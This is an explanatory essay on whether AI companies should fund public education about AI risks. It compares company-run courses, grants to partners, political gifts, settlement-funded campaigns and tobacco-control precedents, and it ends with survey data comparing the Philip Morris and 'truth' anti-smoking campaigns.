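# Should AI Developers Fund Public Education About AI Risks?

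## What AI developers pay for now, and the terms of the question

AI developers are the companies that build and sell advanced AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Several AI companies also pay to teach the public about AI, funding school lessons, teacher training, and campaigns about the technology's dangers and the laws that might limit them. Other industries have faced the question of whether they should pay for such education, and on what terms. Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies have all financed education about their own products, and much of it was ineffective or harmful.

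The question is current partly because of the push for AI education in schools. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called on American schools to build the fundamentals of AI into every subject, starting in kindergarten. According to *‘AI literacy’ is trending in schools. Here’s why*, a New York Times explainer reprinted in The Star, Microsoft announced a $4 billion AI education programme that July, and Google promised $1 billion in September. Microsoft's total includes technology as well as money, and Google's includes access to its Gemini chatbot for every American high school. The question is also current because AI regulation became an election issue in 2026, and some of the money that companies gave for "public education" went to groups that also campaign for particular laws.

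### Terms

AI literacy here means knowing enough about how AI works, fails and is governed to use it, refuse it or judge it sensibly. Not everyone would include refusing it. In February 2026 the US Labor Department issued guidelines that list clear prompting and checking a chatbot's answers among the foundational skills. In *Comprehensive AI Literacy* (2025), a position paper, Tadimalla, Cary and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte object that such operational skills are crowding out critical reasoning. They think a literate student can also decide that a task is better done without AI. They call the definition contested and add that companies increasingly treat schools as a use case for their products. The Kapor Center, a nonprofit in Oakland, goes further and recommends that students examine the technology industry's power, including which companies profit most from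 AI. Two programmes can therefore both teach "AI literacy" and have little in common, and a sponsor may be much more comfortable with one than the other.

Risk communication means telling the public what could go wrong, how likely it is and what can be done about it. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) distinguished between communication for personal action and for public debate, and between informing people and influencing them. The distinction between personal action and public debate also applies to AI. User-level risks, such as trusting a false answer or falling for a cloned voice on the phone, are harms that people can partly avoid by acting differently. Society-level risks, such as an AI-enabled attack on a power grid or a loss of human control over AI systems, are harms that no individual user can avoid.

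Education about user-level risk aims to change conduct, and researchers can check whether people verify an AI's answers or ring a relative back before sending money. Education about society-level risk can only inform people's political judgement about which rules to want and whom to trust with them, and it is hard to inform that judgement without influencing it. A warning about AI-designed weapons, for example, quickly raises the question of what governments should do, and whoever writes the warning usually has a view on that. Individual-responsibility framing makes a different mistake. It treats every danger as though careful users could avoid it, and so presents harm as the result of users' choices rather than of the product, its marketing or weak rules.

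Campaigns also differ in who decides what they tell people. In an industry-run campaign, the companies that sell the product decide the message, or a body they control does. In an independent campaign, the industry may pay, but it cannot appoint, overrule or defund the people who decide the message. A campaign between the two risks capture, in which a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the industry it depends on, even if nobody intends it. For example, a charity has moved some way towards capture if it leaves an awkward paragraph out of a leaflet because next year's grant is due for renewal, even if the funder never asked it to.

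Much of the evidence from other industries is reported as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another; 1 means no difference, and above 1 means higher odds in the first group. Suppose 10 of 100 teenagers who saw a campaign took up smoking, against 20 of 100 who did not. The odds are 10 to 90 (0.11) in the first group and 20 to 80 (0.25) in the second, so the odds ratio is about 0.44. The risk only halved, from 20% to 10%. Readers who mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of risks will therefore overestimate the effect when the outcome is common. Researchers normally report a range with the odds ratio. If the range includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

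### Courses the companies run themselves

The simplest arrangement is for a company to write the lessons itself. In 2017 Google released Be Internet Awesome, a free set of game-like lessons on misinformation and personal data. By Google's count, more than 100 million children had tried it by 2024. Companies like Google teach people about AI in the same way, and the lessons often come with the product. When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in the summer of 2026, it promised not to train its models on what teachers typed in. In August it clarified that teachers who upload student work might still breach federal student privacy law unless their district had approved it.

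Anthropic's Claude Corps, announced in June 2026, works on similar lines with charities. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic pays the members and gives at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each, a total of at least $4 million, along with free credits for its Claude model. The sponsor clearly controls the message in programmes like these. It is harder to tell how much of the spending is education and how much is customer acquisition, because people learn to use AI in general and the sponsor's AI in the same session.

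### The teachers' academy

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, launched the National Academy for AI Instruction in New York. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged a combined $23 million over five years, as Klein (2025) reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*. The academy offers free workshops, online courses and credentials. It aims to reach 400,000 educators, about a tenth of the country's teachers, so the pledges come to less than $60 per educator.

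OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) describes the company's $10 million contribution as $8 million in direct funding and $2 million in engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. Teachers and course developers also get priority access to OpenAI's technology, credits for building classroom tools on it, and help connecting those tools to their schools' systems. These terms don't dictate what a lesson contains, but they do make OpenAI's products the easiest to teach with.

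AFT announced that the union "and a coalition of public and private stakeholders" would lead the academy. Roy Bahat, a union member who first proposed the idea and who heads Bloomberg's venture capital arm, was to join its board. The union did not say whether companies could veto the curriculum. That leaves open the question in the title of Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* (2025).

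Since then the union has shown that it can press a funder. On 9 September 2026 Microsoft signed a binding 30-page agreement with the academy on AI licences in schools (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). The agreement bars the company from training models on student or teacher data, apart from specific safety-related data, and forbids AI "companions" (chatbots that simulate a personal relationship) for students. It also includes audits and legal enforcement. Talks with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York affiliate and helped found the academy, supports the city's one-year ban on student use of AI tools in most of its schools. The agreement and Mulgrew's position both count against the idea that funders have captured the union, but they concern privacy and the use of products, and don't show what the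 academy teaches about the risks of AI or about the companies that pay for it.

### Anthropic and Public First Action

Anthropic's largest gifts for public education in 2026 went to Public First Action, a political organisation. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may lobby for laws and, within limits, take part in elections. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to press for rules on AI.

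On 12 February Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to the group to support "public education about AI", promote safeguards and keep America ahead in AI. It said the group would work with like-minded politicians to pursue transparency duties for the most powerful models, a federal framework for governing AI, no federal override of state laws unless Congress passes something stronger, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic argued that such rules bring companies like itself more scrutiny. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said the group may spend both gifts on public education and policy work, but not on helping or hurting anyone's campaign for office at any level of government. The company said it aimed to raise "the salience of this urgent policy debate".

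Here education starts to become advocacy. The subject is mostly society-level risk, the group wants particular laws, and the condition rules out spending on candidates but allows campaigning for a policy. The group also has ties to committees that do spend on candidates. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* names three, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one bipartisan. They are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Anthropic's condition does not bind other donors, so if Anthropic pays for the leaflets, their money can go to elections. How much this has happened is not public. Anthropic was not the group's only donor. When Public First Action reported raising more than $80 million, it had received only the first $20 million from Anthropic, at most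 a quarter of the total.

The condition does not bind Anthropic's executives either. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported that Dario Amodei made a personal gift five days before the company's second donation. People from other AI companies give to the opposing side. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours lighter regulation, has taken in more than $140 million from backers who include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that by late October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. After the November vote, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans they had backed lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's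 anti-regulatory efforts", but AI developers do not all want the same thing, and one large AI company helps to finance the movement Public First belongs to.

### OpenAI and the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI's best-known child safety effort was a California ballot initiative it backed with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media. OpenAI had earlier lobbied against a state bill on children and chatbots that Common Sense Media co-sponsored. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that the governor vetoed the bill in October 2025. The two organisations then filed rival ballot initiatives, which they merged on 9 January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Its main requirements included age checks, a ban on advertising aimed at children, limits on chatbots that foster emotional dependence, and independent safety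 audits (Common Sense Media, 2026). The headline of the joint announcement mentioned OpenAI's support, and the company had reportedly pledged $10 million to the effort.

Critics thought the measure favoured its sponsor. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, joined child-safety organisations in urging OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. By then the sponsors had paused the ballot campaign and turned to the legislature, and the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition was asking advocacy groups across the country to endorse a list of policy priorities. The San Francisco Standard found that neither the coalition's messages to these groups nor its website mentioned OpenAI, its only funder. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which relays the findings, adds that OpenAI's chief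 executive, Sam Altman, also heads a company that provides age verification. According to Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, lawyers working for OpenAI had set up the coalition, and at least two groups pulled out when they learned of the connection.

Anyone who knew where to look could have found the sponsor weeks earlier. In OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company signed for California's campaign finance regulator on 22 January, the committee's registered name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The form gives no figure for what OpenAI had contributed. The company therefore met a legal duty to name itself in an official record, but the coalition's emails did not tell the people whose endorsement it wanted who the sponsor was.

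### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic made the newest commitment, which could become the largest, on 18 October 2026. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it pledged 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that both companies were outlining plans to share their wealth as they prepared to list on the stock market.

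Anthropic suggested using the fund for large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whom AI unsettles. Its suggestions did not include public education, but the fund could pay for it on a far larger scale than any present programme. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. It also made the fund a limited liability company that it wholly owns, rather than a charity, so that it can switch between forms of giving. Anthropic therefore keeps control over who gets the money.

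### The distance between payer and message

These arrangements differ in how separate the company that pays is from the people who decide what the public hears. Four levels of separation cover most cases in AI and other industries.

| Position | Who decides the message | Who can end the funding | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run | The company, or a body it controls | The company | Claude for Teachers |
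| Grant to a partner | The partner, on terms it agrees with the company | The company, when the grant expires | The teachers' academy |
| Arm's-length body | A separate body with its own board | The company, unless it has handed the money over for good | None of the above |
| Levy or court order | A public body, or people whom it or a court appoints | Lawmakers or a court | None of the above |

The third position relies on arm's-length funding, which is money that companies give voluntarily to a separate body that decides how to spend it. The fourth usually relies on a statutory levy, which the law requires companies to pay and a public body allocates. The two differ in the third column. An arm's-length board may be free to publish whatever it likes this year but still have to consider whether the company will give again, so it counts as independent in the sense above only if the money is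 already out of the company's control.

An arrangement's legal form is a poor guide to its place in the table. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition looked like a partner in name and manner, but it belongs in the first row because OpenAI's lawyers founded it and OpenAI was its only funder. Public First Action belongs in the second row, towards the third, because it has its own founders and other large donors, although Anthropic chose it knowing which laws it would promote. The public benefit fund starts in the first row, but could move down the table if Anthropic gave shares outright to a body whose board it does not choose.

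## Four answers and the case for each

The debate over company money for AI education is mostly about which arrangements to allow. Some people want developers to fund the education and deliver their own message. Others would accept the money but let a separate body decide the message. Some would have the law collect the money, and others want schools and charities to refuse anything a company offers voluntarily. These answers partly overlap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued both for company warnings and for a tax on AI companies. In tobacco control, some of the strongest opponents of industry-run education have run large campaigns with money that tobacco companies had to pay.

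### Developers should pay and speak for themselves

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He wanted AI companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect. He argued mainly that the producers of a technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He added that a warning leaves people a little better off, even if nobody stops the change.

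Developers also learn about the dangers before anyone else. They test a model for months before its release, while outside teachers and journalists usually find out what it can do afterward. In March 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, which combines its research teams studying the limits of new models, how people use AI, and the economy. Anthropic said the institute had access to information that only the builders of the most advanced systems possess, and promised to report candidly. Developers have the money too, as Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action show.

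The last premise is that if developers keep quiet, nobody else will speak. In 2025 Amodei thought most workers didn't know what was coming. Other AI executives had told Axios privately that they shared his concern, but he was the one who agreed to go on the record. The Axios reporters added that the administration and Congress were neither regulating AI nor warning the public.

The usual reply is that frightening claims about a product's power are also good advertising. Amodei gave that interview after a day on stage promoting his company's newest model. When asked about "safety theater" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he answered that people can verify some of his claims now and that others depend on the future. He has since had support from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and has less reason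 to protect the company. Coxon wrote that the people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he said in the post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct.

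Coxon also wrote in the post that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" and voice their fear in private. If that is right, the warnings are sincere, but the public hears a milder version than the staff do. The case for letting developers speak for themselves depends on their candour, so toning down their warnings damages it more than a charge of hype does.

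Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs the institute, says its purpose is to "tell the whole story", both risks and benefits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also calls it a positioning play, since Anthropic has built its brand on being the responsible developer. Both descriptions can be true, but people who hear only the warning can't tell how much of it is branding. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

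A writer at the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge objected more bluntly, answering Amodei's warning about jobs with "Then stop." On this view, someone who warns of a danger while building it owes the public more than a warning. Amodei thinks that no single company can stop AI development, and that the useful thing is to steer it slightly.

Two of the premises have weakened since 2025. A warning has to come from someone the audience believes, and in August 2026 Amodei conceded that AI suffers from a crisis of trust. He said people worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). Developers are also no longer the only people speaking. In October 2026, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down,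 and of a free online introduction to AI safety. The argument from knowledge still holds, but it mainly supports disclosure, since a developer can publish what it knows about its models and leave others to turn that into lessons.

### Developers should pay, and a separate body should decide

Defenders of this arrangement accept that a company should not write the lessons about its own product, but they think it can fund the lessons without putting its message in them. They also argue that AI will enter classrooms even if a school system or a union refuses to deal with AI companies. The teachers' union AFT made that argument when it founded its academy. In its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025), the union called the partnership a matter of "strategic necessity, not blind trust". It argued that AI was already changing schools, that the federal government did not want the union's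 voice, and that staying away would have left teachers out of decisions about their own work.

Randi Weingarten, the union's president, tried to guard against favouritism by having more than one funder. According to Fortune (2025), she first discussed a partnership with Microsoft's Brad Smith in 2023, and later approached OpenAI so that the training could be "agnostic", meaning sessions could use any company's tools. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, more than half of the total, and Anthropic only $500,000. Rival funders can stop one another from using the academy to promote a single product, but they do much less to guard against an interest that all three share, such as having more AI in schools.

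In May 2026 Weingarten said the companies had so far "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, though she found them slower on other matters (Education Week, 2026). Her word is not independent evidence, because she is the partner who took the money. She is the person best placed to notice a company asking for changes, but it is harder for her to know what a course designer leaves out without being asked.

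Google's funding of Experience AI, a free programme for children aged 11 to 14, shows how a division of labour can work. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, paid for the first lessons and supplied experts, while the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity for computing education, led the writing. Google's philanthropic arm then paid for 27 partner organisations in 25 countries to spread the course, which has reached an estimated 2 million learners. In *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (Lee, Madaio and colleagues, 2026), the people who run the programme describe lessons on bias, on how language models work, and on ethical and social questions. The lessons also present DeepMind staff as role models, which suits the sponsor, though the charity may well have chosen them freely because it wanted pupils from many backgrounds to see themselves in the field.

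The company is more involved in the content of AI Quests, a game the same authors describe. Google Research developed it with Stanford University and a design studio. Pupils predict floods or detect an eye disease, problems Google's researchers have worked on, and learn how human judgement and data quality affect an AI system. Each quest ends with a video in which those researchers explain how they use AI responsibly. More than 200,000 people finished quests in the first six months. Lee and colleagues, who include Google employees, acknowledge that such partnerships raise questions about power and what boundaries to set.

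A harder test of the idea is a body that publicly judges its own funders. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products for children, takes money from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, as well as from wealthy individuals and the Walton Family Foundation. Common Sense Media says the institute alone is responsible for its research and has complete editorial independence over the results it publishes. The institute discloses on its website that some of its funders make products it tests. Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", Tech Policy Press reported.

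A funder whose flagship product gets a "high risk" label has plainly not bought the verdict. But Common Sense Media was already publishing critical assessments of leading chatbots before it launched the institute, so the old ratings are weak evidence of the new money's effect. Later ratings, from the years when the grants come up for renewal, would be better evidence. The organisation has ties with OpenAI beyond the grant, through their joint California ballot measure.

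### Developers should be made to pay

Voluntary donors can stop giving at any time. Compulsory payment would remove that choice, and some developers are open to the principle. In the 2025 interview Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. He admitted that this was not in his economic interest. His concern was lost jobs, not education, but a legislature could use the same tax to pay for teaching.

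The most detailed plan for public education comes from two former advisers at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds*, Laroia and Slaiman (2026) want states to divert part of the money they win from technology companies into a Digital Resilience Fund. In a later article, *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era* (2026), they explain why they would not leave the task to the companies. The public needs to hear that chatbots make things up, are poor at verifying facts and may pass on what users tell them as training data for future models. Developers have marketed chatbots as oracles, research assistants and friends, and have little financial reason to tell the public about these problems.

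They also think fines on their own achieve too little. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over privacy violations. Its share price rose after the announcement, and within a few years the agency was trying to reopen its privacy orders against the company because of further alleged violations. The $5 billion went to the US Treasury, as federal law requires for FTC settlements. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a separate agency, may spend some penalties on consumer education. State attorneys general often have more freedom to direct settlement money towards causes that match the purpose of a lawsuit.

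Under the proposal, a state or group of states would first compensate the victims of whatever a company had done. Part of what remained would go into the fund, which an independent nonprofit, an existing public foundation or a state grant programme could run. Laroia and Slaiman list six things for it to pay for:

1. advertising campaigns that counter the companies' own marketing, including a "touch grass" message on the platforms where the harm occurs;
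2. independent research on how AI affects behaviour and mental health;
3. teaching in schools, libraries and community groups about how AI systems shape behaviour and how to deal with deepfakes;
4. quick responses to new dangers, such as toolkits for teachers, while legislation and lawsuits are still under way;
5. campaigns to tell workers their rights over hiring software and surveillance;
6. investigators and technical experts whom several states could share.

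Money from each case would go toward addressing the harm alleged in it. Money from a case about a chatbot that endangered minors could pay for AI lessons in schools or for psychological research, and money from a case about deepfakes could pay for a campaign on spotting synthetic images. To prevent misuse, the authors suggest a narrow mandate, a list of approved uses like the one in the national opioid settlement, and public dashboards that track the spending. They want state legislatures to write these rules into law.

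Their model is the 1998 tobacco settlement, which created the organisation behind the "truth" campaign. The campaign's advertisements exposed tobacco marketers' tactics, and evaluators later credited it with keeping many teenagers from smoking. They also cite settlements that made American mortgage companies pay for housing counselling, opioid companies pay for treatment and prevention, and Volkswagen pay for a $2.7 billion environmental trust that replaced old diesel engines. These show that states can make a wrongdoer pay for repair and prevention. Of these settlements, only the tobacco one produced a mass campaign to change public opinion of a product.

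Courts may be reluctant to order this funding. In the Google search monopoly case, Judge Amit Mehta refused Colorado's request for a public education fund because the states had not connected Google's distribution agreements with the public's opinion of other search engines. He also found their lack of detail about the programme "fatal". Laroia and Slaiman treat the ruling as a guide for the next attempt. The connection should be easier to prove in consumer-protection cases, which depend on what buyers believed, and the ruling does not limit negotiated settlements.

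Large sums have become available since they wrote. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $16.68 billion to settle claims by 51 attorneys general that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and harmful to children, according to the Monopoly Busters Caucus' *Meta Settlement Confirms the Danger of Big Tech Surveillance to Our Kids*. Bond (2026), in *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, raised the possibility that the settlement marks a turn in efforts to rein in the technology industry. Education will have to compete for the money. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, wrote in Valley News that the state should spend a fraction of its $92.7 million share on a privacy and digital protection division for its attorney general. Her proposal is close to the sixth use on the list above and would not fund the third.

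The scheme has two gaps. First, whether the companies or the politicians of the day can steer the fund depends on who appoints its board and who can dismiss it. Laroia and Slaiman treat the fund's precise institutional form, which includes these rules, as less important than the principle of spending the money on resilience. Second, a settlement needs a harm that somebody can plead in court, so it suits user-level risks such as scams and harmful chatbots better than dangers that have not yet produced a victim. Laroia and Slaiman suggest that legislatures could broaden the mandate. A levy on all developers would avoid this problem because it does not depend on anyone having broken the law.

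### Voluntary industry money should be refused

Tobacco control has the most developed argument for refusal, much of it in guidance on the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Article 5.3 of this treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* begin from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between those interests and public health. Tobacco is addictive and deadly, and companies earn more when people use more of it, so a company and a health ministry have no common goal for a partnership. The guidelines therefore recommend that governments not accept, support or endorse any youth or public education that the industry organises or takes part in. They add that gifts create a conflict of interest even when nobody promises a favour in return.

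The guidance on advertising leads to the same result for a different reason. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation article 13* (2024) classify a youth smoking prevention campaign run by a tobacco company as corporate promotion. If the company pays someone else to run the campaign, the payment counts as a contribution, which the treaty treats as sponsorship. Under the guidelines, governments should prohibit both. The test is whether an activity has the "aim, effect or likely effect" of promoting tobacco, so a campaign can count as promotion even if the company's intentions are sincere. Under a third set, WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 12*, governments should ensure that bodies doing tobacco education or research take no industry money, direct or indirect. Governments need only follow the guidelines as far as possible within national law, but the summary published by Campaign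 for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) still includes the advice against industry education.

Cheryl Healton made the sharpest version of the argument in 2002. She led the American Legacy Foundation, which ran the truth campaign, and had just published a study that linked Philip Morris's advertisements against youth smoking with higher odds that teenagers would start. She told the company to get out of the business of prevention, saying that tobacco companies "have a profound conflict of interest that cannot be overcome". According to California Healthline's *Philip Morris Anti-Smoking Ads Do Not Work*, Carolyn Levy, who oversaw the advertisements, had serious questions about how the foundation ran its study. Philip Morris ran an advertisement only if more than 90% of the adults and children who tested it said that it clearly told people not to smoke. That test measured whether viewers understood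 the message, but Healton's concern was whether they went on to smoke.

Tobacco companies had paid for Healton's foundation as well. It came out of the 1998 settlement, and by 2002 it was the country's largest anti-smoking advertiser, ahead of Philip Morris, which was spending more than $100 million a year. Healton could hardly have objected to tobacco money itself, but she did object to tobacco companies deciding what an anti-smoking campaign tells teenagers. The Article 5.3 guidelines make the same distinction. They advise governments to refuse political, financial and educational contributions from the industry, except compensation under legal settlements and payments required by law. For education programmes, the Article 12 guidelines suggest earmarked taxes, licence fees or special foundations, all protected from industry interference.

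Refusal therefore fits well with compulsory payment. Its main opponents are people like Weingarten, who believe that a gift with the right conditions can leave the recipient free.

In the AI debate, critics of the teachers' academy come closest to the WHO position. Truthdig's *Randi Weingarten's AI Betrayal* calls the academy a Trojan horse that lets technology companies lock in long-term influence over public education. *An Uncomfortable Union*, a Substack essay, follows the same reasoning as the tobacco argument. It argues that a union exists to protect teachers and the companies want to push AI into schools and eventually replace teachers, so the union should not take their money. This argument depends largely on whether the companies do want that. AFT says it entered the partnership partly to protect jobs and to make sure that AI supports its members instead of replacing them.

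Child-safety groups have used similar language about legislation. The coalition that wanted OpenAI's ballot initiative withdrawn told the company in a letter that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules". EPIC, which joined the letter, noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. When OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress, Josh Golin of the advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the bill's momentum but said that the voices to listen to were those of parents and advocates (*Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA*, 2026). Neither group was talking about school lessons, so their reasoning carries over only if a company that explains chatbots to children has the same conflict of interest as one that drafts the rules on its own liability.

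Refusing company money also has a drawback. Tobacco control groups could turn down industry gifts because they had other money from settlements and taxes. No levy or court order yet funds AI education in the same way, and a school that declines a company's grant may end up using the company's free lessons anyway, with no partner organization between the school and the company.

### Where the answers part

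Behind these arguments lie four disagreements that evidence can help to settle.

One question is whether industry funding causes these campaigns to fail. Education campaigns often change little, whoever pays for them, and Laroia and Slaiman themselves mention the doubts left by the "Just Say No" drug campaign of the 1980s. If industry campaigns fail only because telling teenagers things rarely works, refusing the money gains nothing and collecting it by law achieves little. Answering the question requires comparing industry-run and independent campaigns on the same subject with similar audiences.

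People who think the funder matters still disagree about how. If the problem is that a company dictates the script, a separate author solves it. But influence may also come through the choice of which charity to fund, the charity's hopes for the next grant, or its reluctance to embarrass a partner, and a separate author doesn't prevent any of these. Distrust is a different problem, because even an accurate message can fail when the audience sees who paid for it. In that case, even a scrupulous developer would do better to let someone else speak.

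The case for refusal depends most on whether AI developers resemble tobacco companies. The WHO drafters call the tobacco industry's conflict with public health irreconcilable because its product is addictive and lethal. Many people use AI with no obvious harm, and a customer who knows when a chatbot is likely to be wrong may be more satisfied. But developers earn more when people use AI more, and an honest course might teach some pupils to use it less. The resemblance could also be closer for some risks than for others.

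The remaining disagreement is over whether safeguards hold. Companies and their partners can easily promise editorial independence, but the promise isn't tested until the partner publishes something that hurts the funder. By 2002 Lorillard, one of the tobacco companies in the 1998 settlement, was alleging that the truth advertisements "vilify" the industry. A voluntary donor with the same complaint could have stopped giving.

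## Tobacco companies' campaigns against independent ones

Between 2000 and 2002, American teenagers could watch two national anti-smoking campaigns on television, which allowed a nearly fair comparison of an industry-run campaign with an independent one. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, ran "Think. Don't Smoke". The American Legacy Foundation, whose board was mostly state officials and health experts and had no member from the tobacco industry, ran "truth".

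### Two ways of talking to the same teenagers

"Think. Don't Smoke" aired from 1998 to 2002. Its advertisements showed teenage role models who had firmly decided not to smoke and gave reasons such as "my mind" and "my body".

Truth followed in February 2000. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002), a report that Legacy published, says Legacy assumed that teenagers take up smoking to show that they are independent, rebellious and willing to take risks. Legacy therefore tried to turn that rebellion against the cigarette companies, and marketed truth as a youth brand like Nike or Sprite, with T-shirts, stickers and a website. The advertisements avoided telling viewers not to smoke. Legacy's most effective one, "Body Bags", told them that the industry markets a product that kills 1,200 people a day, and showed young people taking action against it.

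In the same report, Legacy criticises Philip Morris for a "just say no" approach that left out addiction and long-term damage to health. Legacy was describing a rival, but the two campaigns clearly differed in message as well as sponsor, so either could explain any gap between their results.

### What the telephone surveys found

Legacy commissioned one telephone survey just before the truth campaign began and another about ten months into it. The second reached 6,233 people aged 12 to 17, of whom 75% could recall at least one specific truth advertisement and 66% could recall at least one from Philip Morris.

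In the journal article *Getting to the truth*, which shares its title with the report, Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002) used the two surveys to compare the campaigns' effects. Teenagers who had seen truth advertisements held stronger anti-tobacco beliefs, while those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally did not. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of the article, agreement with the beliefs that truth promoted shifted by 6.6% to 26.4% in the intended direction. The largest shifts were in the belief that tobacco companies lie about health risks and in the wish to join anti-smoking efforts. Teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements had lower odds of believing that the companies lie.

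The effects on smoking itself were less clear. Teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were more open to smoking, while the link between the truth campaign and weaker intentions to smoke was marginally significant. California Healthline described these results as changes in the odds that a teenager would begin smoking, but the surveys asked about intentions for the next year, and many teenagers who intend to smoke never do.

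*Sustaining 'truth'* (Farrelly, Davis et al., 2009) extended the comparison to eight surveys of 35,074 teenagers over the truth campaign's first three years. Exposure to truth was associated with steady improvements in attitudes and intentions, while exposure to the Philip Morris campaign was associated with a more favourable view of the tobacco industry. Each survey questioned different people, however, so the study could not track whether individual teenagers smoked after seeing the advertisements.

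### Following the same pupils

Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) followed individual pupils in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, surveying them three times between 2000 and 2002 in 83 schools across seven American communities. Of the 34,740 who took part at the start, 16,327 completed all three surveys. In the second and third surveys, pupils reported how often they had seen each campaign in the past year. Those who answered "often" or "very often" both times counted as having high recall. About 31% had high recall of truth, compared with under 7% for "Think. Don't Smoke".

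The researchers then asked what had changed by the last survey. To measure new intentions, they looked only at pupils who had none at the start, and to measure who took up smoking, only at those who had not been smoking. They adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, television viewing, friends and relatives who smoked, a taste for risk, school performance and anti-smoking lessons, among other things. The table compares pupils who had high recall of a campaign with pupils who had seen it rarely or never. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval for each odds ratio.

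| What the pupil reported in the last survey | Share of pupils | Odds ratio, truth | Odds ratio, "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will try a cigarette soon | 4.1% | 0.48 (0.32–0.70) | 1.76 (1.10–2.83) |
| Will probably smoke in the next year | 15.8% | 0.85 (0.69–1.05) | 1.02 (0.77–1.35) |
| Will probably be smoking in five years | 10.0% | 0.62 (0.48–0.81) | 1.13 (0.75–1.68) |
| Would accept a cigarette from a best friend | 15.0% | 0.85 (0.70–1.03) | 1.09 (0.82–1.45) |
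| No longer firmly against smoking | 8.2% | 0.78 (0.62–0.99) | 1.19 (0.90–1.59) |
| Smoked in the past 30 days | 16.7% | 0.75 (0.63–0.88) | 1.19 (0.88–1.63) |
| Smoked on at least 20 of the past 30 days | 9.1% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.07 (0.71–1.62) |

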